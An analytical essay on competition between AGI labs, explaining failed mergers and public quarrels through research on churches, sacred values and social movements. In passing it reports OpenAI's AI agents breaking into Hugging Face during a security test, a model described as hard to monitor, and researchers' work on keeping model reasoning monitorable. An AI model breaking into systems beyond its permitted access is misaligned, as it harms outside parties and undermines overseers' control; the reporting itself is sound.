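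xAI added a well-funded competitor, and its safety record is poor. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children, according to Axios. Musk had promised an AI that would offend people by telling the truth, but that does not explain these failures. They do not show how xAI would handle a superintelligent system either, though they are a reason to doubt that a founder's fear of AI makes his company careful.

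Competition also limits what the more careful labs can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures. A founder could count this as a success, but there is little evidence about how well those measures work over time.

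Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to assess. It had released no product by July 2026, so it had put no direct commercial pressure on anyone. That month Nvidia took a substantial stake, which the lab said would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The lab's secrecy may protect its researchers from the demands of customers. But it also prevents competitors from knowing how far the lab has got, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such hidden progress makes restraint harder for everyone.

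## Why AGI projects do not merge

If competition makes AGI more dangerous, competitors could reduce the danger by merging. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers where they are possible, and in 2018 OpenAI promised something close to a merger. Yet none of the main AGI projects has merged with another. Shared belief may keep them apart even when the terms are good, or their mergers may fail over price and control, as mergers between ordinary companies do.

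Three episodes came close enough to a merger to help decide between these explanations. In 2017 and 2018 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and then to attach it to Tesla. In 2019 Amodei tried to protect OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause in a deal with Microsoft. In November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board members discussed a merger with Anthropic. Research on churches and on moral conviction suggests what to look for in each case.

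### Reunions among churches

Organisations built on belief do merge. Some of the best-known mergers among American Protestant churches reunited closely related denominations. The northern and southern Methodists, who split over slavery in 1844, merged in 1939, and the northern and southern Presbyterians merged in 1983 after 122 years apart.

These reunions came long after the original dispute had ended. Slavery was gone by 1865, but the two Methodist churches stayed separate for another 74 years. To win over the southerners, the merged church put most of its Black congregations into a segregated jurisdiction. Some southerners still refused to join and founded their own church.

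A merger can also start new quarrels. *Sources of Schism*, in First Things, quotes Sutton and Chaves' conclusion that mergers and foundings "sharply raise the likelihood of schism", although their separate figures for mergers were too imprecise to establish this. One of their examples suggests a possible reason. The Plymouth Brethren split in 1848 over who could take communion, after an attempt to enforce one policy on every congregation. Separate churches can keep their own policies, but a merged church may have to choose one. Two AGI projects that merged would likewise need one rule about when a model is safe to release, and one person with the final say.

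### When a better offer makes things worse

Churches seldom buy one another, so their history cannot show whether a generous price would overcome a difference of belief. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) examines that question in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute, using surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

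All the participants opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about. Some also said they would refuse any trade, however much it benefited their people. Ginges and colleagues called these participants moral absolutists and said that they treated the issue as a sacred value. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

Each participant then read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, read a basic version, a third read the same deal with a material incentive, and a third read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Three of the experiments used these terms:

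| Participants | Basic deal | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
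| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The incentive made non-absolutist participants less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The size of the payment cannot easily explain this, because the same thing happened when the incentive was a life free of war and terrorism.

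Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that a settler would express intense support for violence by about three-quarters. The concessions did not make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so they probably did not work by offering practical reassurance.

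This reaction does not seem to require religion. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran, one of the researchers, as reporting the same reaction over Iran's claimed right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. People responsible for reaching a settlement can react this way too. Atran interviewed leaders for *Reframing Sacred Values*, and Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any talks about the right of return.

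Companies differ from these groups in ways that weaken the comparison. A founder who regards a lab's independence as sacred might take a generous bid as an insult, but a merger also depends on directors and investors, who may just want the money. A researcher can also accept money for the sake of the belief, because it buys the processors the lab needs to pursue its purpose, whereas a payment to the Palestinian government does not bring a refugee any closer to home. Finally, the participants were reacting to hypothetical deals that they had no power to sign.

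The experiments suggest that if a project holds its independence sacred, larger offers should make it more hostile, and a rival's admission of fault should achieve more than money.

### Musk, control and Tesla

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money to build AGI, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the company, control the board at first and be chief executive. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's article, also says he demanded majority control.

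In a September 2017 email, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They objected that, for the same reason, it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

Early in 2018, Musk proposed combining OpenAI with Tesla instead. He forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and commented that this was "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, and that even then the chance was small. The others declined, and he left OpenAI's board that February.

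The email about dictatorship is good evidence that belief mattered. It was a private message to the man paying most of the bills, sent at a time when, according to Long, the company urgently needed money. The senders turned down a rich backer who shared their stated purpose and their fear of Google, which is what the sociological explanation predicts.

But the founders were also bargaining over their own shares and jobs. Altman testified, Bloomberg reports, that he was frustrated because Musk's proposed division of equity did not reflect the other co-founders' work. He acknowledged that Musk was offering a lot of money and had a valuable name, but said he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya". A founder of any start-up might object in the same way to an investor who wanted most of the company.

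Later events suggest that control was the main obstacle. OpenAI's leaders were willing to depend on a large company with shareholders when they accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, but Microsoft did not ask to run the lab. Musk had no such trouble merging SpaceX and xAI, since he controlled both. Even so, control and belief are hard to separate here, because the founders' belief was largely about who should control AGI, and a fear of dictatorship would have mattered much less in a dispute over an ordinary company.

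Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money can cause offense, but there is little sign of that here. Musk offered money in return for control, so a refusal does not show that anyone was offended by the money itself.

### The merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), two months after the Tesla proposal. Its merge-and-assist clause covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

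The promise is consistent with the rest of the charter, in which OpenAI wrote that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. In principle, then, the company could succeed without building AGI itself. OpenAI kept citing the promise for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, alongside a cap on investors' returns, among arrangements meant to give the company good incentives.

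This clause is easy to confuse with a separate one in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once someone achieved AGI. Willison reports that the Microsoft clause appeared to lapse in April 2026.

Amodei had helped draft the charter. During the talks over Microsoft's 2019 investment, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and the first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

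Roose's version, as Long reports it, is different. Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry out the clause. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the veto to get the deal done or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it.

In one account Altman denies that the veto exists, and in the other he blames Microsoft for it. Both could be true if they describe different conversations, but the denial and the blame would be different kinds of dishonesty, and a failed negotiation would not be dishonest at all. Both accounts seem to rest heavily on Amodei and his notes. In both, Microsoft got the veto, which is the part that matters for mergers. Microsoft's later statements are compatible with this. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships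 Beyond Control* (2025) quotes the British competition regulator as saying that Microsoft had acknowledged being able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019, but that is a broad legal phrase and need not refer to a veto.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to want the right to block a merger. The project most likely to be ahead of OpenAI in 2019 was DeepMind, which belonged to Google. Microsoft was investing $1 billion in OpenAI and would not have wanted it to hand over its staff and research to one of Microsoft's main competitors. On this evidence, investor rights could have stopped a merger even if the people at both labs had trusted each other.

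OpenAI had promised to stop competing and to help. Despite the veto, it could have done so without merging, by sharing research or lending staff. But Microsoft was paying for technology it could sell, and would have had little reason to keep paying a lab that had stopped competing.

Amodei's anger fits the idea that he regarded the clause as close to sacred, but his behaviour fits it less well. He accepted a promotion later in 2019 and stayed at OpenAI for more than a year after finding the provision. The quarrel seems to have damaged his trust in Altman more than his willingness to work at a company with a powerful investor.

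### Who decides which rival qualifies?

Even without Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether the clause applied, because the charter gave no test for "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" and named nobody outside the company to judge whether a competitor qualified. A judgment in the competitor's favour would have ended the independence of OpenAI's leaders and eliminated much of its investors' expected profit.

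People can honestly misjudge whether a rival is as trustworthy as they are. People who started or joined an AGI project because they distrusted the others are likely to see a rival's faults clearly and to have reasons for excusing their own. If they concluded that a rival was equally trustworthy, they might wonder why they needed a separate lab.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows a further weakness in OpenAI's promise, which would have applied mainly to rivals against whom a race was already fairly safe, rather than those OpenAI distrusted most. A team has little enmity towards a rival it regards as value-aligned, and in the model's two-team example both teams took full precautions when enmity was low. The promise would still have been useful with a well-meaning rival when several other teams were also in a close race, since in the model even mild enmity is dangerous when there are more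 teams.

OpenAI would also have needed to know how far ahead the rival was. To judge whether the rival had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, it would have had to forecast the progress of another company's unpublished research. The rival could exaggerate its progress to get help or conceal it to avoid being copied. In a close race, each lab could honestly believe that it was ahead and that the other should stop.

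OpenAI could have fixed some of this in advance by naming an outside panel, publishing the standards a rival had to meet and requiring its investors to accept the panel's decision. The panel might still make mistakes, but it would not be giving up its own company by deciding in the rival's favour. Amodei's attempt to keep the veto out of the Microsoft contract addressed only the investors. OpenAI's own leaders, whom he distrusted, would still have decided who qualified.

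### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has moved away from the clause without clearly cancelling it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left it out of the company's five new principles. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its policy agenda that these principles guided its work. But later that month, on 24 June, the charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact.

The formal position in late 2026 is therefore unclear, but few people at OpenAI can be relying on the promise. The closest statement in Altman's principles is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could be useful, and it does not depend on finding one rival worthy of help, but the statement is only a prediction, whereas the charter made a commitment. In the same document, Altman promised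 to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the clause.

### The weekend after Altman's dismissal

The closest two leading AGI projects have come to merging was in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday the 17th, and over the weekend its remaining members discussed with Dario and Daniela Amodei whether Anthropic should merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership.

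The participants disagree about how the merger proposal came about. The Information reported within days that the board had approached Amodei, partly to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever, who was a director at the time of the proposal, testified about it in a 2025 deposition. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* says he identified Helen Toner, another director, as the person who suggested the merger, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* he said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner replied on social media that she had not made the call happen.

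They also disagree about who was in favour. In *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy about it". He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, and that none were opposed. Toner said this was wrong too. Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling other people's attitudes from two years earlier. Although Toner knew her own attitude, she was publicly answering a claim that made her look ready to give the company away. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that the talks took place and said he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, Reuters reported. His share of OpenAI was by then worth about $7 billion.

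The sociological explanation does not easily explain Anthropic's reaction to the merger proposal. The Information reported that, by Sutskever's account, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". Its founders had left OpenAI after a bitter quarrel less than three years before, whereas the northern and southern Methodists took 95 years to reunite. Amodei had written in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and the board had just removed Altman. If Anthropic's founders mainly distrusted Altman, his dismissal removed their main reason for staying apart.

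Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions in their experiments to have no practical value, whereas a merger after the dismissal would have put Amodei in charge of both labs. His interest therefore shows that he was willing to reunite on his own terms, but it is little evidence of whether he would have accepted a merger under someone else. Sutskever's reluctance is just as hard to interpret, since he may have been loyal to OpenAI or worried about working under a man who had once opposed putting him in charge.

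The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised what Sutskever called "practical obstacles." He did not say what they were, but Marketing AI Institute plausibly guesses that they concerned the two companies' agreements with investors. Amazon and Google had recently agreed to put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft had reportedly held a veto over OpenAI's mergers since 2019, so all three would have had a reason to object.

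OpenAI's board also had only a weekend, whereas companies normally spend months examining each other's contracts and finances before they merge. It was looking for a chief executive more than for a way to end the race. The Information named three other people the board approached about the job, including Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who took it temporarily. The talks with Anthropic are therefore a poor test of whether two labs would merge for the sake of safety.

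Even if the merger had gone ahead, Anthropic would have had trouble keeping OpenAI's staff. On Monday the 20th, employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever. The letter came too late to explain why the merger talks failed, but it kept OpenAI together under Altman, who returned within days. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering to hire anyone who left. Semafor argues that Microsoft blocked the dismissal through this offer, not through a board vote.

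The employees who signed were threatening to join one of the largest companies in the world, which is hard to reconcile with a strong shared identity based on devotion to a non-profit's purpose. Loyalty to Altman and to one another explains the signatures better. So does money, because many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Some presumably also believed that AGI would be safest if the team stayed together, wherever it worked.

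In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The charter lent some support to this view, since it described helping others to succeed as a way of fulfilling OpenAI's mission. Almost everyone who worked there rejected the idea, and their resistance came from attachment to the organisation, its leader and their shares in it rather than from the charter.

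### A principled reason to stay apart

Fear of an AGI dictatorship, like distrust of a rival, can prevent a merger. Someone with this fear has reason to object to any merger, even between two trustworthy labs, because it would leave fewer people in control of the technology. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and also to help whichever careful project was about to build it first.

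In 2018 OpenAI worried about a competitive race and saw helping a rival as the way to avoid one. Its leaders now put more weight on the danger of concentrated power. In April 2026 Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring, as Euronews reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, he and Brockman wrote that competition between companies "helps prevent a concentration of power".

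The argument is serious, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing. Merging the two leading labs would leave one fewer competitor and would probably make the merged lab much more powerful than any other. Whether that would be safer depends on whether haste or concentrated power is the greater danger, and people who are equally worried about AGI disagree about this.

A merger would also be harder to arrange now than in 2023, regardless of what the people involved believe. OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation kept only 26% of it. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* put the company's value at more than $500 billion after the change. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the new board members are pressing for better returns to investors and that another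 sudden dismissal is unlikely. Two companies of this size would also need to satisfy antitrust regulators, who could object even if every founder, director and investor wanted the merger.

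## How labs define themselves against one another

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling similar products, hiring the same kinds of researchers and preparing to offer shares to the same investors. Each needed to give customers, researchers and investors a reason to choose it over the other. Protest groups that share a cause face the same pressure, and sociologists have studied how they respond.

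### Competition among groups that want the same thing

*Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979) treats the groups in a movement like firms in an industry. It says that groups with similar goals "ought" to cooperate but depend on the same sympathisers for money, time and loyalty. The groups also compete for what the paper calls symbolic dominance, which a group achieves by convincing sympathisers that its programme, tactics and leaders are the best.

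Zald and McCarthy expected conflict to grow when resources shrink. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, separated from its legal fund in 1957 so that gifts to the fund would stay tax-deductible. Donors kept confusing the two for 22 years. Then, while money for civil rights groups was declining, the NAACP tried to stop the fund from using the NAACP initials.

Zald and McCarthy also expected more conflict among exclusive organisations, because their members rarely belong to two groups at once, so one group's gain is another's loss. They use this to explain why small, sect-like groups fight bitterly with groups that outsiders can hardly tell apart from them. Members of these small groups are scarce, and each has taken a lot of effort to recruit and train.

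The same reasoning applies to how groups treat each other after a split. Malcolm X's Organization of Afro-American Unity competed with the Black Muslims for the same exclusive members, and the conflict became murderous. Friends of the Earth broke away from the Sierra Club after losing several debates about tactics, but people could support both groups. The Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list, and the two later worked together.

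Zald and McCarthy expected groups with similar audiences to quarrel more as they moved further apart on goals and tactics, so closeness in belief does not cause hostility in their theory. They illustrated their hypotheses with cases but did not test them on data.

AI labs are exclusive in the same way, but the hypothesis about shrinking resources fits them badly. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and early March 2026, Goldman reported, and its quarrel with OpenAI worsened in the same weeks. Perhaps the two companies were short of things other than money, such as leading researchers and government favour.

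In *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, King and Soule (2008) studied peace, women's and environmental organisations active in New York State, which they identified from protests that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1986, according to AcaWiki's page on the paper. Groups that never protested would not appear in such data.

King and Soule took part of their theory from research on brewing. When a few large brewers try to sell to everyone, they do a poor job of serving drinkers with unusual tastes, and small specialist brewers can survive by selling to those drinkers. King and Soule asked whether protest groups find niches in the same way, and whether those niches let the groups survive.

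King and Soule found that groups facing more competition adopted narrower goals and tactics. Less established groups also specialised when a few organisations dominated their movement. Specialised groups were less likely to survive unless the movement was highly concentrated. King and Soule measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the groups' shares. The index is 0.2 for five equal groups and 0.4 when one group has 60% and the other four have 10% each.

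A small lab competing with large companies in 2021 therefore had a good reason to specialise in safety, whatever its founders believed. But Anthropic is no longer a niche company. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A company of that size can stay distinctive by advertising its differences or by making sacrifices that its rivals refuse to make, and Anthropic has done both.

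### The "healthy alternative" and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic's staff understand that its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. In messages to colleagues, Amodei compared OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He also compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

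Anthropic criticized OpenAI more mildly in public. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl campaign that attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for deciding to put advertisements in its chatbot. The campaign drew on a real difference in how the companies planned to make money, but that difference has little to do with AGI, and viewers could agree with the campaign without having an opinion about whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

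Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". In the same post on X, he wrote that OpenAI would never run ads the way Anthropic had depicted, and that it wanted to reach billions of people who could not pay for a subscription. He said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people and wanted to control what others did with AI.

Altman offered customers and recruits a different moral contrast, between a company that trusts the public with AI and one that does not. Brockman had drawn much the same contrast from his 2016 argument with Amodei over whether to tell the public what was coming.

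The two companies repeated this argument in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, organised a letter urging the US government not to restrict them. OpenAI and Google signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading lab to decline. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that less capable open models were "a public good", though he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous.

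Both sets of charges are awkward for the people making them. Anthropic sells much the same kind of product as the companies it compares to cigarette makers. OpenAI signed a letter in favour of open models, but like Anthropic it relies on closed ones that customers can use only on the company's terms.

### Military work and political money

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether it could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Altman then announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued the Trump administration.

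Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". His distrust dated from his years at OpenAI, and he interpreted a new contract in light of it.

Altman presented the deal differently, saying that OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If he was right, the two companies wanted similar limits and differed mainly over how firmly a contract had to bind the government to them.

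Zald and McCarthy described a similar process in social movements. Authorities prefer to deal with the groups that ask least of them, and the groups they reject then accuse the accepted ones of selling out. An accepted group can become more acceptable to the authorities by attacking back. The government's choice of partner can therefore start a quarrel between groups or worsen an existing one.

The companies' political money has also gone in different directions. Brockman gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums. Amodei called the donation "evil". In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. Brockman was backing a president and Anthropic a policy, so the two gifts are not exact opposites. But Axios writes that Anthropic has pushed harder for regulation than any other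 lab, supporting state AI laws and proposing a federal regulator to screen advanced models before release.

### Who should make the decisions?

The labs also argued over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

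Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, though it leaves difficult cases in between, such as an AI that decides who gets medical treatment. None of the three leaders publicly defended handing over control of society, so their stated goals were closer than their remarks about one another implied. The dispute also gave OpenAI a chance to present itself as the safer company, a position Anthropic had claimed since its founding.

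### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Labs must also decide how closely their staff may work with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. This may be boundary policing, which means declaring who counts as a true member of a group and penalising people who blur the line. It may also be an ordinary dispute about confidential information.

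Two of the three worked with outside organizations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, when OpenAI let it examine internal records of a July incident. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, mainly by preserving people's ability to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

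Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported the reasons the three fired employees say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

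Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves at greater length in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the company was still making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed, discussed his work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to revoke it, but the department failed to do so. She had opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

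The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

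OpenAI has not published the details, so its case is impossible to check. But employers often keep such details private, and explaining a leak can mean repeating the secret. METR declined to comment.

Several facts favour the ordinary explanation. Any company with valuable secrets may dismiss people who mishandle them, and Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox rather than a rival or an outside safety group. OpenAI said it would keep working with independent evaluators. It did not accuse the three of holding the wrong beliefs, and claimed to share their views.

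Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety groups, which is the evidence that it was policing its boundaries. OpenAI's public explanation for the dismissals did not mention this objection. Only the dismissed researchers have described those conversations, and they may have misunderstood the company's reasons or left some out. If their account is right, OpenAI was protecting its information rather than its doctrine. The limits on outside contact were probably unclear, because OpenAI had recently asked some of its safety staff to work with people outside the company.

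Better evidence would include the written rules that the three broke, whether OpenAI treats staff the same way when they share similar information with commercial partners, and whether METR keeps its access. A company that wanted only to stop leaks would have no reason to withdraw that access.

### Are the differences real?

According to Axios, Anthropic is more openly confrontational than OpenAI, even though the two are "not always that far apart intellectually or commercially". The labs' stated commitments mostly support this assessment.

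Anthropic and OpenAI have moved closer together on whether to stop when a model may be unsafe, and neither now promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic once promised to hold back on its own if necessary. Goldman reported that it revised this policy in early 2026 and would no longer unilaterally delay developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. OpenAI had already written, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities, that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

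OpenAI and Anthropic have also made similar promises about outside evaluators. Altman said on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, which he described as ongoing and similar to an employee's. OpenAI repeated the commitment after the October dismissals. OpenAI also let METR see internal records of a serious failure, which is better evidence of its commitment than the promise because the investigation embarrassed the company.

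The companies' conduct has differed most on military use. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military and warfare uses in 2024 and took classified work on terms that Anthropic did not trust. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over its limits, so they are hard to dismiss as marketing, though a reputation for refusing may also help it recruit. Anthropic was still willing to take part in war. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that American forces used a targeting system that included Claude to choose and rank targets in Iran during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

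Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies differ less than the harshest public language suggests. Much of the remaining disagreement is about character. Amodei doubts that Altman will keep his promises, and a customer cannot settle that question by comparing the policies.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's origins in OpenAI make it especially hostile to that company. The strongest attacks on record target Altman and Brockman, but Amodei compared other rivals as well as OpenAI to tobacco companies. Google is a poor comparison because it has invested in Anthropic, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to be polite about it.

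### What public quarrels do to later agreement

Differences between groups can make cooperation easier. Zald and McCarthy expected groups with different but compatible specialities to agree more readily than groups that do the same job in the same way. During the Freedom Rides against segregated buses, for example, the NAACP provided lawyers for jailed activists from CORE, another civil rights group. Levitsky (2007) also suggests in *Niche Activism* that specialised groups can come to rely on one another.

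OpenAI and Anthropic both build frontier models instead of dividing the work in this way, and each presents itself as the company to trust with them. If Anthropic's appeal to recruits and customers depends on OpenAI being less trustworthy, an agreement that relies on OpenAI's word weakens that appeal. Altman has a similar problem if he calls Anthropic controlling and then accepts safety rules that it helped to write. According to *Competition and Cooperation*, wanting the same resources makes organisations competitors, but their social identity influences whether they compete or cooperate. Years of public accusations presumably make OpenAI and Anthropic more likely to compete.

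A government can also divide labs more easily when they are already quarrelling. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic with less harm to itself because another leading lab was willing to take the work. If the labs had refused certain uses together, the Pentagon would have found their refusal much harder to overcome, but Anthropic would have had to rely on a company whose leader it considered dishonest.

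Rivalry over safety can still raise standards without an agreement, because a company that wants to look careful may copy its competitor. OpenAI's promise on evaluators is an example. This works better for visible measures, such as letting in auditors, than for slowing down, because each company would need to know that the other was also slowing down.

Personal ties between the labs can survive their leaders' quarrels. Zald and McCarthy expected groups to cooperate more when they share board members and supporters, partly because information travels between them. Labs rarely share directors, but their researchers write papers together and change employers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of the outside safety organisation Apollo Research. The three dismissed researchers had started a cross-industry paper on monitoring AI before they joined OpenAI. In July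 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing labs signed a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development, and Anthropic joined as a company. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about such contacts. The negotiators of any later agreement would need people who know and trust their counterparts at the other lab.

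## Disputes among AI safety groups over who counts as safe

Like labs, academic centres, charities and protest groups try to make AI less dangerous and want the public to see them as careful. They compete for donors, recruits and political attention, and disagree about which dangers matter most, whether a conscientious person can work at a lab, and whether any lab deserves to call itself safe. Two lines of research make opposite predictions about whether the most bitter conflicts occur between groups that have the most in common or between groups whose beliefs are furthest apart.

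### Near relatives or distant ones

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Conflict* (1908) that people with much in common often treat one another worse than they treat strangers. Strangers expect to disagree, but when people agree about nearly everything, a single difference stands out and can feel like an attack on the whole relationship. Simmel thought this was especially true of the renegade, a former member who has joined the other side, because both sides remember having agreed.

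In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Lewis Coser turned Simmel's essay into a set of propositions and distinguished the heretic from the renegade, who abandons the group's values. A heretic still claims those values but wants to serve them in another way, and so competes for the loyalty of the same members. Coser considered the heretic the greater threat. By this definition, Amodei was a heretic when he left OpenAI, since he kept its stated purpose.

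The psychologists Judith White and Ellen Langer looked for this pattern in *Horizontal Hostility* (1999) and a later study with Michael Schmitt. They asked members of minority groups to rate other groups that resembled their own to different degrees. Vegans rated vegetarians much more harshly, relative to the general public, than vegetarians rated vegans. In a Greek sample, supporters of the most conservative party thought worse of the party most like theirs than of a liberal one. The hostility ran mainly from the stricter group towards the similar but more mainstream one. White and Langer attribute this to the mainstream group blurring a distinction that the stricter group's identity depends on.

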